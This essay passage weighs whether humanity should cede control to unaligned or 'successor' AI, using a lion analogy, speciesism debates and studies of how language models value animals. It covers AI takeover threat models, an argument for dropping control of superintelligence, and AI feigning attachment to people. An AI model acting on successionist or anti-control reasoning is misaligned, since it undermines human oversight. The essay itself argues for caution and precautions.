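Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, is more cautious than Shiller. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with aligned AI is worth 100, that gamble is worth 90, so a future under a good successor must be worth more than 90. Christiano guessed that an unaligned AI's own flourishing might recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align it, though he said that more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90%. By his guess, a typical unaligned AI would fall far short of the standard, but some might meet it.

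Christiano distinguishes between an AI that matters morally and an AI that wants good things. We might owe kindness to a conscious AI and still be horrified by what it would do with the universe. Human lives have value, for example, but humans have still been bad for chickens. He thinks that what an AI wants matters far more for the long-run future than whether its own life is worth living.

People who expect to be proud of any AI tend to compare it to a child. Christiano thinks a corporation is just as good a comparison, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxy in pursuit of something like profit. He also worries that companies will train systems to seem sympathetic, so that anyone who doubts whether those systems deserve control looks heartless.

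*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* objects that people undervalue unaligned AI because they picture a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. That criticism is fair, especially for systems that have learned from human writing. But human-like values don't guarantee a good successor, since humans built factory farms.

Christiano's main argument for accepting some unaligned AIs is the golden rule. If we would want another civilisation to hand us control rather than risk extinction, perhaps we should do the same for a civilisation like ours. He imagines a scheme, which he admits is wildly implausible, in which civilisations simulate the evolution of new intelligent life, test whether the simulated beings are kind enough to step aside in the same situation, and let them take over only if they are. Kind civilisations would in effect swap places, and fewer of them would die out.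 If the lions had tested whether humans would step aside for somebody else, we would have failed, judging by how most people react to Shiller.

Christiano would prefer an aligned AI even if he knew how to build a good successor. With an aligned AI, people could keep thinking about what they want and hand over control later, whereas nobody could reverse a handover that turned out badly.

### Williams and the charge of speciesism

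The physicist Max Tegmark describes a party at which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of speciesism for putting humans ahead of digital life. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the term in the 1970s, and the philosopher Peter Singer popularized it. *Science and Speciesism* quotes Singer's definition of it as a bias towards the interests of one's own species and against those of others. Singer argues instead for giving comparable interests equal consideration, whoever has them. By that principle, if an AI could feel pain like ours, its pain would matter as much as ours.

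The philosopher Bernard Williams defended siding with humans in "The Human Prejudice", a lecture published after his death. Grau (2016) sets out his argument in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. Williams denies that there is any cosmic point of view from which humans are more important than other creatures. They are more important *to us*, and he thinks that is enough to justify siding with them. He argues that critics who value rationality or self-awareness instead face the same problem, because those qualities have no cosmic importance either. These qualities matter because we value them, and we also value human beings.

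Williams imagines that aliens wiser and fairer than we are arrive and conclude that the world would be better without us. He thinks the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?" (quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth*, 2011). He regards loyalty to one's species as an ethical idea we already have, rather like loyalty to a culture under threat. Singer's answer, which Grau also quotes, is "I'm on the side that does what is right". Singer thinks that if a fair and well-informed judge really found that removing humanity was the only way to avoid much greater misery, we should accept it.

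In the lion case, Williams's view lets lions side with lions and humans with humans. We could without contradiction be glad that we exist, admit that the lions should have refused to create us, and refuse to create our own replacements. This view is attractive, but loyalty does not help anyone who belongs to neither side, and it would not persuade an AI loyal to other AIs.

An obvious objection is that racists also side with their own kind. Williams replies that racists have usually relied on false claims, for instance about intelligence, whereas people who care about humans as humans rarely offer any further reason and don't seem to need one. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that species is as arbitrary as race, since it comes down to chromosomes and who can breed with whom. He argues that we would hardly care if we discovered that half our neighbours were made of silicon. Grau answers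 that Williams means "human" in its everyday sense, and that we would go on thinking of those neighbours as human. This is a good answer, but if silicon neighbours can count as human in the everyday sense, an AI that lived among us for long enough might too, which Williams's admirers may not want.

Williams also attacks the idea of an impartial observer who takes in all the suffering in the world. He thinks such an observer would find it unbearable and want to destroy the planet. Singer and Savulescu reply that the observer would also feel the world's happiness. Grau doubts that this would much comfort anyone who felt every creature's pain. He may be right, but a person can compare amounts of suffering without feeling all of it, as a doctor does when deciding which patient to treat first.

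In *Bernard Williams*, a memoir of his former supervisor, McMahan makes what is probably the best objection to Williams's argument. Special ties can give me stronger reasons to help someone, such as my own child, but they don't make it much less wrong to kill a stranger. He also thinks that belonging to the same species is a very weak tie, closer to sharing a race than to being someone's parent. If he is right, Williams's argument can't excuse factory farming or tormenting a conscious AI. But it can still excuse the lions, because refusing to create humans would have harmed no outsider. People who decline to build a superintelligence don't harm an outsider either. They may well be speciesists, but the worst thing about speciesism is the harm it does to beings who already exist.

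Recent forum essays defend loyalty to humans more bluntly. *It's OK to be biased towards humans* argues that people on both sides of the debate make the same mistake when they ask whether AI has some valuable human trait, such as intelligence. If human worth depends on one trait, someone can always build a machine with more of it. The essay's argument also covers friendly aliens, but it gives no exact account of what they would need to have in common with us. One reader suggests the capacity to suffer. Another asks what we should do about an AI that suffers unless it can take the Earth apart. This is a serious problem for anyone who simply adds up welfare, because a person who can create minds at will can create as many as he needs to tip the total in his favor.

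*Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* compares replacing humans with replacing a forest by plastic plants that are greener and more fragrant. Anyone who lists what she loves about a forest will leave things out, and a machine that maximises the list will lose whatever she omitted. The essay concludes that we may defend our own line of descent without proving that it is objectively best. Readers object that a better forest would obviously not be plastic, and that the same right would let AI companies defend their business and AIs claim the whole galaxy. One reader says he feels no closer to humans living 10,000 years from now than to AIs. The essay's warning about lists is still convincing, and it would apply to lions who agreed to make way for humans because humans were better at getting food.

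### If the new beings felt nothing

Suppose the lions could have made creatures that behaved exactly like humans but had no experiences. These creatures would have built the same cities and laid the same snares without enjoying any of it. There would be no gain of 1,000 units, but the lions would still lose their 90. None of the four views would then favour creating them, unless the creatures did some good for animals that can feel.

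With AI, we would probably have to decide without knowing whether the new beings have experiences. If the chance that they do is *p*, and their lives would then be worth 1,000 units, the expected gain is 1,000*p*. If the only loss is the lions' 90 units, the expected gain exceeds it when *p* is above 9%. If other animals also lose 400, *p* has to be above 49%. A real calculation would also need to include the chance that the experiences are bad, because a system that suffered while it worked would add to the losses.

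Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create conscious AI, it would be extremely hard to avoid both building systems that threaten us and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. Some ways of making an AI safe, such as closely controlling what it wants, might be wrong if the AI deserves that consideration. So an AI's experiences could give us both a reason to create it and a reason not to.

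### Waiting, or making kinder humans

The lions could have waited instead of refusing for good. If humans were going to flourish for a million years, a delay of a thousand years would have reduced their gain by about a thousandth, or 1 unit out of 1,000. If the lions could have used that time to cut their own losses from 90 units to 60, waiting would have increased even the impartial sum by about 29 units.

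People might learn a great deal in a thousand years, whereas real lions would have learned nothing. Kulveit thinks humans could become much wiser, individually and together, and should do so before considering any handover. A wiser humanity might still choose a handover, but it would be much better able to judge.

Waiting could also harm people, because a superintelligence might cure diseases that will kill them during the delay. These people exist now, so they have a complaint against waiting that merely possible beings lack. How long we should wait depends on how much safer each extra year would make us. It also depends on whether everyone would wait, since a pride that held back while its neighbours created humans would have lost its land anyway.

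The lions might also have made humans who cared about lions, the equivalent of aligning an AI with human interests. Creating humans would then have been good for lions, and most of the lions' complaints would no longer apply, but this would not settle whether it was good overall, counting everyone's interests impartially. An adult lion eats around five kilograms of meat a day, so a million well-fed lions would need tens of thousands of wildebeest every day. Humans devoted to lions would probably have farmed wildebeest to feed them. Similarly, an AI that cared only about giving people what they want today might keep chicken farms running.

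## What the more capable owe the less capable

Chicken farming is a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes that a superintelligence would be kind to people. Humans understand far more than chickens do, and have used that understanding to breed, house and kill chickens more cheaply. One might predict from this that a superintelligence would treat us in much the same way. One might also conclude that it would be *justified* in doing so, because we would have no principle left to object with. Someone can accept the prediction without accepting the justification. For example, a man who robs his neighbours may well expect them to rob him, if they are anything like him, but they would still be wrong to do it.

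### Farmed animals and the law

*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that people kill more than 70 billion farmed land animals and over 100 billion farmed fish a year. More recent United Nations figures put the number of land animals above 80 billion, most of them chickens. World meat production has grown from about 70 million tonnes in 1961 to more than 350 million now.

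Laws to protect animals have also multiplied. Britain's Parliament passed an act against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022 covers octopuses, crabs and lobsters. A European Union ban on barren battery cages for hens took effect in 2012. In January 2024 South Korea's parliament voted to end the dog-meat trade, with penalties starting in 2027.

An optimist can point out that Parliament legislated for the welfare of crabs without fearing them or expecting anything in return. As people became richer and learned more about animals, they began to care about some that they had previously ignored. But the same wealth and knowledge made factory farming possible, and the number of farmed animals grew much faster than the protection they received. Laws also tend to be strictest where people have to give up least. South Korea passed a ban on the dog meat trade in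 2024, when few people there still ate dog, but no country has banned chicken, which far more people eat. *David Pearce reads The Antispeciesist Revolution* (Socrates, 2014) reproduces an essay in which the philosopher David Pearce observes that animals, like inanimate objects, are legally property. Welfare laws can give a hen a bigger cage, but the farmer still owns her and decides when she dies.

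So far, greater ability has made people more concerned about animals and more able to harm them. This history may be weak evidence about intelligence, since people in 2022 were not naturally much more intelligent than people in 1822.

### Whether AI would learn from our example

*What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?*, published by the animal-rights group Rise for Animals in October 2026, quotes Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He describes a future in which AI uses up what people need and treats them "like we treat any other animal", without any personal hostility. Lions lost most of their land to the same indifference. The group adds that AI learns from human writing, which often assumes that cleverer beings may do as they like with less clever ones, and that a system that absorbed this principle could apply it to us. It fears that AI might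 even farm people, and concludes that we should start practising the care we want AI to learn.

The idea that an AI would farm humans is hard to believe, because people farm animals mainly to eat them, and an AI would have no such use for our bodies. The point about training is more plausible, although the human writing that models are trained on also includes two centuries of arguments against cruelty.

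Pink-Howitt (2026), in *Did He Who Made The Lamb Make Thee?*, treats the fear of a stronger mind as an admission of how we treat everything weaker. He points out that Frankenstein's creature, who asks his maker to "do your duty towards me", turns violent only after his maker has abandoned him. If AI were like the creature, treating it well would be our best protection. But AI could also harm us without any grievance, as a builder harms ants by paving over their nest. Guilt may explain why people imagine the danger so easily, but it is not evidence that the danger is unreal.

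*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* partly bases its standard for superintelligence on human conduct. The test scores a system from 0 to 1 on how far it uses weaker agents for its own goals, how far it controls them, how much it cares for them without benefiting, and how highly it ranks its own survival. To pass, the system must score well above 0.5 on everything except care, which only has to fall between two limits. In one example, a household robot can help a broken toy robot or leave it broken for the sake of efficiency. Under these rules, a robot that looked after every weaker machine and exploited none would fail. The standard may fairly describe how humans have behaved, but it would be a strange goal for training an AI system.

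### How language models weigh animals

Researchers can check what AI systems have learned from us about animals. In *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022), Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues were the first to describe a "speciesist bias" in AI, and they looked for it in image recognition, language models and recommender systems. They mostly compared farmed animals with pets, because a pig and a dog have similar abilities but people treat them very differently. They also worried that machine learning is conservative because it learns from how people have behaved in the past. Once companies have built that behaviour into products, it may be hard to remove if people's views change.

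Jotautaitė and colleagues (2025) gave 17 language models 1,003 statements, such as one praising a pigskin jacket. On average, the models identified 86% of the statements as speciesist but rated only 34% as morally wrong. They rated statements about fur as wrong far more often than statements about meat (49% against 28%), a pattern similar to Western public opinion. Four models also had to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. They complied 59% of the time when the animals were pigs, cows or chickens, but refused 95% of the time when they were cats, dogs or dolphins.

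Two further experiments asked seven models whom they would save. In the first, the models could rescue only one of two sinking boats, and they nearly always chose one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs. They favoured humans more strongly than American adults did, and much more strongly than children aged five to nine.

In the second experiment, a human and a chimpanzee were dying and there was medicine for only one. American participants favoured the human whatever the patients' mental abilities. When the abilities were equal, all seven models favoured neither patient. When the chimpanzee was cleverer, five models gave it the medicine and two favoured neither. The models' choices seem to depend less on species and more on mental ability than people's do, which might also explain why the models saved the humans in the boats.

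This is not reassuring if a superintelligence replaces the chimpanzee, since the human is then the less able patient. The result is tentative, though, because the descriptions drew attention to mental ability. The models might have relied just as readily on an irrelevant feature if the descriptions had stressed that instead. Giving one patient the only dose is also very different from thinking that patient is entitled to exploit the other.

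A model's answers to a researcher may not match its actions. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) introduced *ANIMA*, a set of 26 questions that require models to reason about unfamiliar cases, including fictional species. Models that simply refuse to discuss these cases get low scores. MANTA, another recent test, challenges a model three times to see whether it abandons its stated concern. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) objects that all such tests measure text, and instead examines models that have tools and can act. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents will give something up to avoid killing animals. This is close to the question that matters for people, because the hope that a superintelligence would leave us some sunlight depends on its sacrificing a little of its own goals for the sake of something weaker.

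### Whether a wiser mind would be kinder

Some people expect a superintelligence to outgrow whatever it learned from us. *The Superwisdom Thesis* argues that such a mind would become wise as well as clever and would therefore preserve humanity. The paper also argues that trying to control it is the greatest danger, because control would keep human limitations in a far more powerful form.

The standard reply is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which Russell used against LeCun. According to this thesis, almost any goal could go with almost any level of intelligence, because better planning helps a system reach its goal whatever the goal is. There are a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind could not hold a complicated goal, and a system that wanted to be less intelligent would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, so it doesn't imply that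 a superintelligence is as likely to want paperclips as to want people to flourish. The way developers train a system could make some goals much more likely than others.

Moral realists can accept all this and still hope that a superintelligence would discover the facts about right and wrong. If those facts exist, it probably would, since it would be very good at discovering other things. It is less clear that it would act on them. Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has at least some motive to avoid it, but a stronger motive can outweigh that one, as in people who think factory farming is wrong and still eat chicken. Other philosophers think a mind could know what was right and not care, like a con man who understands what he is doing to his victims.

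The moral facts might also turn out not to favour us, for instance if they required replacing humanity with something happier.

Cox (2015) argues in *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI* that mainstream ethical theories are badly suited to making AI friendly, because they let a lone reasoner arrive at rules that are supposed to be universal and absolute. A superintelligence that worked out our interests this way might never ask us what they are, and so might never learn that it had made a mistake.

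Language models so far provide little support for the idea that ability brings moral concern. Jotautaitė and colleagues found no consistent tendency for more capable models to condemn the mistreatment of animals. Three successive Claude models judged 30%, 19% and 21% of the statements to be wrong, and the figure for Gemini models fell by about six percentage points with each version. These are only a few models, now well behind the best ones, and judging more statements wrong is a poor measure of wisdom. But *The Superwisdom Thesis* proposes that developers give up their constraints in the expectation that wisdom will follow, and they would learn whether it had only after the constraints were gone.

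### Autonomy, sentience and newborn babies

Whether a superintelligence would be justified in using people depends on what gives a being moral status. Immanuel Kant thought it was autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself by reason. In his view, beings that have autonomy are ends in themselves, and nobody may treat them merely as a means. Kant believed that animals lacked it and had no moral claims of their own. He still opposed cruelty to them, as Hagendorff and colleagues explain, because he thought it weakened the compassion people need for one another.

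Kant's view gives humans fairly strong protection, since we would be no less autonomous once something cleverer existed. His reason for sparing animals would protect us much less. A superintelligence that regarded us as Kant regarded animals would need to be kind to us only if cruelty to us made it crueller to its equals, and it might be able to mistreat us without treating them any worse.

Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the question was "not, Can they *reason*? nor, Can they *talk*? but, Can they *suffer*?" On this view, moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pain and pleasure. Under Singer's principle of equal consideration, which builds on this view, a pig's pain from a broken leg matters as much as the same pain in a person, though only the person has an interest in keeping the right to vote. The principle would also require a superintelligence to count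 our pain, however unintelligent it considered us.

Kant's view has trouble with people who can't govern themselves by reason. Newborn babies can't yet, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities never will, while an adult pig can solve problems that they can't. Anyone who thinks people may eat pigs because pigs lack reason has to explain why eating a baby would be monstrous. One answer is that the baby will learn to reason, but this doesn't cover disabled adults who never will. Another is that babies and disabled adults belong to a species whose members normally reason. This covers all humans, but it makes a being's status depend on what others of its kind can do, so a chimpanzee that learned to discuss ethics would still have the status of an ordinary chimpanzee.

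People who make this argument, such as Singer, usually want pigs to be treated better without babies being treated any worse. The argument is effective against ability as the sole ground of moral status because most people hold their view about the baby so firmly.

*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* starts from the principle that if one being deserves more consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain it. The paper uses this to argue for AI rights and concludes that we would probably owe more to human-grade AI systems than to human strangers. By the same principle, a superintelligence that wanted to use us would have to name a relevant difference between itself and us. Given the case of the baby, greater intelligence does not seem to be enough.

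### If people may eat pigs

Many people defend eating pigs by saying that humans are more intelligent. A superintelligence could argue that it is further ahead of us than we are of pigs, and claim the same right over us.

Most philosophers who resist this conclusion say that personhood is a threshold humans have already passed. A person can understand reasons, plan a life and make promises. Everyone who can do these things has the same basic rights, however well they do them, so a professor of logic has no more right to life than someone who failed maths. John Rawls compared this equality to being inside a circle, since a point near the centre is no more inside than one near the edge.

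It is a little suspicious that the threshold lies between us and every other animal. Creatures that could keep all their resolutions and never contradicted themselves might draw the line above us, and regard our promises as we regard a dog's good intentions. Defenders of the threshold answer that nobody has described an ability that would justify a status higher than a person's. That is true, but such an ability could exist without our being able to describe it, just as pigs can't describe promising.

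Even if a superintelligence had a higher moral status than we do, we would not necessarily lose ours. A firefighter may rescue a child from a burning house before a dog, but this doesn't entitle anyone to experiment on the dog.

A simpler reply is to admit that being smarter than pigs never justified eating them. Some people conclude that humanity should protect all sentient beings now, so that no AI or alien can cite our treatment of animals to justify mistreating us. This might influence a system that had learned its values from us or was open to moral argument. It would not stop any other system, just as being vegetarian does not protect a person from a lion.

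Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested on a podcast in 2025 that developers build AI that cares about sentient life, which he thought might be easier than making it care about humans alone. *Moral Value for Sentient Animals* warns that giving moral value to every sentient animal could lead to human extinction, mass extinctions of other species or ecological collapse, unless someone adjusted the system with extraordinary care. Part of the problem is how many animals there are. A 2022 estimate puts the world's ants at about 20 quadrillion, or 2.5 million for each person. If ants are sentient, and an AI gave each ant's interests more than 1/2,500,000 of the weight it gave a person's, the interests of all ants would outweigh those of all humans, and the AI might turn our cities over to ants.

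This is a serious objection to adding up everyone's interests, but sentience could instead give each being a right against certain kinds of treatment, and that right would not weaken as the number of ants grew.

### Good's rule

I. J. Good proposed that you should treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. This rule can be applied without agreeing on what gives a being status. Vinge remembered hearing it in the 1960s but could not find where Good had published it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule*, the ordinary golden rule had a very limited social scope in the cultures where it began. Good's version extends it to beings of different rank.

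What the stronger party might gain from the rule is a kind of insurance. Even a superintelligence might someday meet something stronger, and would then benefit from a general practice of sparing the weak. Suppose it thinks that the chance of such a meeting is *q*, that sparing us would raise its own chance of being spared by *d*, and that its survival is worth *V*. Sparing us is worthwhile if the cost is less than:

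*q × d × V*

If *q* is 10% and *d* is 1%, it should be willing to give up a thousandth of *V*. If *q* were 1% and *d* one in a million, it should still be willing to give up one part in a hundred million. That is over twenty times the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, which is 4.5 parts in ten billion.

The weak point is *d*, which could easily be zero. The stronger being might never learn how the superintelligence had treated us, or might not care. The most likely stronger being is a later AI that the superintelligence builds itself, and the superintelligence would probably rather choose that AI's goals than rely on setting a good example.

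Vinge thought that if *we* could follow the rule, this might be evidence of how plausible such kindness is in the universe. Our treatment of the 80 billion land animals is discouraging evidence. The rule also needs some interpretation, because what a hen wants, such as a dust bath, differs from what a human wants, such as a vote. Humans could at least tell a superior what they wanted, and some have already tried. In *Epistle to the Successor*, Chakrabarti (2025) updates a letter asking future AIs to be nice to life on Earth, and looks for arguments that could persuade a mind whose values and ways of thinking were nothing like ours.

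### Citizens, neighbours and pigeons

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that what we owe animals depends on their political relation to us as well as their sentience. They would make domesticated animals citizens. People bred these animals to depend on human society, so the animals have a right to live in it, to receive care, and to have their interests count when people decide what is good for the community. A cow can't vote, but some citizens with severe cognitive disabilities can't either, and people who know them well help work out what they want.

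Wild animals would have sovereignty over their territory. They are competent to run their own lives. People should not take their land or manage them, but may help in some disasters. Donaldson and Kymlicka propose a third status, "denizenship", for pigeons, squirrels and other animals that live among us without being domesticated. Denizens may stay, but they don't get the full benefits or duties of membership.

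Most people would probably choose sovereignty for humans. It would let us keep our land and govern ourselves, as lions would have done if people had stayed away. But sovereignty suits beings that can manage alone. If we had come to depend on AI as cows depend on farmers, a superintelligence that withdrew out of respect could leave us to starve. A superintelligence that strictly avoided interfering might also let people die of diseases it could cure.

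Citizenship would give us a share of what the superintelligence produced and a say in what it did. We could speak for ourselves, but AI citizens could copy themselves and outvote us. A superintelligence might also decide that it understood our interests better than we did, as owners do when they take a cat to the vet. Pigeons are less exposed to this kind of control, but a city can cull them when they become a nuisance.

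The best arrangement for humans might be sovereignty with a right to ask for help, such as a small country has with a powerful ally. Small countries have had this for long periods, usually because the ally wanted them to stay independent or because other powers would have objected to an invasion. With a superintelligence, we might have only the first protection. No country has adopted the scheme in *Zoopolis* for animals.

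### Treadwell and the bears

Treating another being well does not ensure that it will treat us well in return. Carlsmith compares two documentaries about people who tried to befriend animals. In *My Octopus Teacher*, Craig Foster dives every day in a kelp forest off South Africa until an octopus reaches out and touches his hand. Later she rides on his hand and rests on his chest. Carlsmith admires Foster's gentleness but notes that he had little to fear from her.

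Werner Herzog's *Grizzly Man* is about Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska. He petted them, said he would die for them, and refused to carry bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. One of the men who cleaned up the site thought Treadwell had behaved as if he were among "people wearing bear costumes". Herzog saw "no kinship, no understanding, no mercy" in the bears' faces.

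Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to approach the bears as fellow creatures. They can probably suffer, and their suffering still matters even though one of them ate him, just as an enemy soldier's life still matters while he is shooting at you. Treadwell's mistake was to assume that the bears felt the same bond. Developers train AI systems to seem human, and a system may gain by seeming more attached to us than it is. It would also understand us far better than a bear could. A person might therefore find it much harder than Treadwell did to tell whether an AI cared about them in return.

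An electric fence would have done the bears almost no harm, and Treadwell could still have loved them. Some precautions with AI, such as limiting which computers a system can reach, would similarly do the system little harm. Others might wrong a conscious system, as Bradley and Saad warn, and would need a stronger justification. But leaving out a harmless precaution isn't kind to anyone. Treadwell's girlfriend died because the camp had no protection, and the rangers who went to recover the bodies shot two bears.
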